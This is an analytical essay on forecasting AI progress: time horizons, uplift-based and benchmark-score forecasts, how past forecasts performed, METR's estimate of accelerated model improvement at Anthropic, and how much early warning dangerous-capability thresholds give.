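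*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the required 80% horizon from three years to one. Shortening the required horizon removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February 2026. A work year is about 11 doublings longer, so a steady four-month doubling time would reach it in the autumn of 2029. The mid-2028 date therefore depends on growth speeding up enough to save another year or more.

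By August, the forecasters themselves were looking for alternatives to time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, name two "huge weaknesses" of relying on them. First, it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Second, people strongly disagree about how far growth will outpace an exponential. The three forecasters prefer a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how fast uplift minus 1 is doubling and extend that trend.

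Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1 means no speed-up, but it creates a new floor effect. If an early uplift was between 1.02 and 1.10, then uplift minus 1, the quantity that doubles, was between 0.02 and 0.10, a range of 2.3 doublings.

The latest forecasts are much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest among them, gave even odds of it happening before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

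Their biggest reason was METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. They then kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median date of February 2027. When they also required the histories to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

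Filtering in this way is risky because it bases the forecast on the rare histories that match a result that was unlikely under the model. If the model's structure is wrong, those histories may fit the new number for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, which mostly ignore further speed-up from automation, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

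### Forecasting scores through an intermediate measure

A forecaster can also predict benchmark scores directly. A straight line through the scores works badly near 0% and 100%, so several researchers first forecast a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score:

ability = a + b × release date

score = σ(c × ability + d)

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tests six forecasting methods on 38 language models, using earlier results to predict later ones. Two methods predict scores directly from training compute or release date. The other four predict them through an intermediate measure, either the main factor common to several benchmarks or an Elo rating, a chess-style score based on which model's answers people prefer.

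They chose to predict Elo rating from release date and then benchmark score from Elo rating, and they forecast results for the beginning of 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test, they predicted 54% for agents with simple scaffolds and 87% for the best agents. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 81% by then, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points (0.45 logits) too high, a small error for a forecast made a year ahead. They had worried that their forecast would be too low, because it didn't account for models that reason at length before answering.

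This method can use old models that score zero on the target benchmark, because they can still have useful Elo ratings. But fitting c and d requires at least two models with different scores above zero on that benchmark. If every model scores zero, we can still use the first equation to predict future ability quite well, but we can't use the second to convert that ability into a benchmark score.

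### The forecasting record

Forecasts of time horizons have missed in both directions. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt looked back at arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 had just reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

The faster-than-exponential curve from AI 2027 also predicted faster progress than occurred. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had 25 minutes in August. Opus 4.6 had a little over an hour the following February. The scenario also forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

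Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 more systematically. They found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026 after more data arrived. Although they were grading their own forecast, the result is fairly credible because it counted against the forecast.

Forecasts for 2026 have tended to underestimate growth. On January 14, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the estimate because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, half of Cotra's median with ten months of the year left. By March 5, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and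 guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

METR's November figure of 27 hours comes from new, harder tasks. It is close to Cotra's first median, so it makes the January forecast look better than the March correction. If Opus 4.6's 12 hours on the old tasks had doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached about 70 hours by November and would be close to 100 by the end of the year, which would make the correction look better. Either forecast can therefore look right for the same models, depending on which tasks METR uses. Forecasters who predict a time horizon should name the task set and say what happens if that set saturates first.

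People also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

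Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure compares slopes of the index, not doubling times. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

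METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

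There are at least two other ways to read the index. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did not. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic's change in late 2025 might be the same gain from large-scale training in reasoning, a year later.

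The other reading is that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and progress then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz thinks this view was defensible for the public models, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well.

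These readings lead to different forecasts. A single jump makes every forecast date earlier by a fixed number of months. A lasting change in slope halves the remaining time to any target on the index. If AI caused the speed-up and better AI causes more of it, growth will keep accelerating, as in the faster-than-exponential curves.

Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work for the third reading to be true. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling its overall pace through algorithms alone would require them to improve about two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or four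 to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess for the speed-up needed today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The similar figures give this reading some support, but self-reports of productivity are weak evidence and the calculation depends on several uncertain assumptions.

### Benchmark hours and company hours

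Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is far less capable of real research work than the forecasts imply. The AI 2027 scenario gives 80% time horizons more than 110 times as long as those in either company's own figures for its models.

Naam also extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

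Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam's 26.7 hours at 80% success is almost the same as the 27 hours METR later measured at 50% success. In METR's original paper, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon. Dividing the 27 hours by that ratio gives an estimated 80% horizon of roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. OpenAI's figure is about 23 to 34 times shorter than that, not 133 times. METR's new tasks are harder than its old ones, which may account for some of the difference, but a forecast should start from the measured horizon where there is one.

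A gap of 20 or 30 times is still large. Naam answers three objections to the comparison in an addendum: the capabilities index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the real tasks may be impossible. The last could matter a great deal for an 80% horizon. Suppose AI can't do 15% of a company's tasks, however short they are, perhaps because it lacks access to something. It then has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, this makes the 80% horizon a quarter as long. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, there is no 80% horizon.

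A large gap between kinds of work is also unsurprising. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The rule that errors in the level matter little for forecasts does not hold for a gap this large. A twofold error shifts the forecast date by one doubling time, but a 25-fold error shifts it by 4.6, which is 17 months at the current rate and 33 months at the old one. Forecasts of when AI will do a month of ordinary company work should add at least that much to the benchmark date, and more if real-work horizons are also growing more slowly, as Naam found.

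Naam's argument and METR's finding at Anthropic could both be right if AI speeds up the parts of research that are easy to specify. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while Naam looked at messier work at two other companies. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published the same detail.

### Early warning from a floored benchmark

AI developers and governments use benchmarks to anticipate dangerous capabilities. A score of zero is reassuring, but models may develop the capability soon afterward.

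Suppose a model fails all 50 tasks on a test of dangerous skills, and its developer wants to act before the success rate reaches 20%. The 95% upper bound on the current rate is 5.8%, only 1.4 logits below that limit. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 1.9 logits a year, and those on FrontierMath Tier 4 by about 5.5. A model series starting at the upper bound could reach 20% in nine months at the slower rate, or three months at the faster one. If the model instead fails all 300 tasks on a larger test, the upper bound falls to 1%, and these minimum warning times rise to 20 months and seven months.

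These are minimum times for a given rate of growth, and the true success rate may be far lower. The developer can't tell from a score of zero whether the next model or the tenth will cross the limit. AISI's Zero Energy range went from no successes to complete success in one model generation. Milestones and easier versions of the task can give earlier warning.

A developer can also set a warning threshold well below the dangerous level. The time between reaching the threshold and reaching the dangerous level is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two levels. If the threshold is a quarter of the dangerous horizon and horizons double every 3.6 months, the developer has about seven months. If it tests every three months, nearly half of that time could pass before anyone notices that a model has crossed the threshold. A developer that wrote its policy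 when the doubling time was seven months would have expected 14 months of warning.

Thresholds can fail even when no model scores zero, because the measurement is too noisy. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the highest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, which also said that the overall figure plausibly exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible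 that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also includes two. With a measurement this uncertain, a developer that waits for clear proof of crossing the threshold will act late. Acting when a crossing is plausible will sometimes be too early, but for a warning that is usually the less harmful error.

Outsiders get their warning even later, because they can test only released models. In December, *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) noted that Anthropic had mentioned an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. The trend line in METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, so the internal model is about three months ahead, which is most of one doubling time at METR's current rate.
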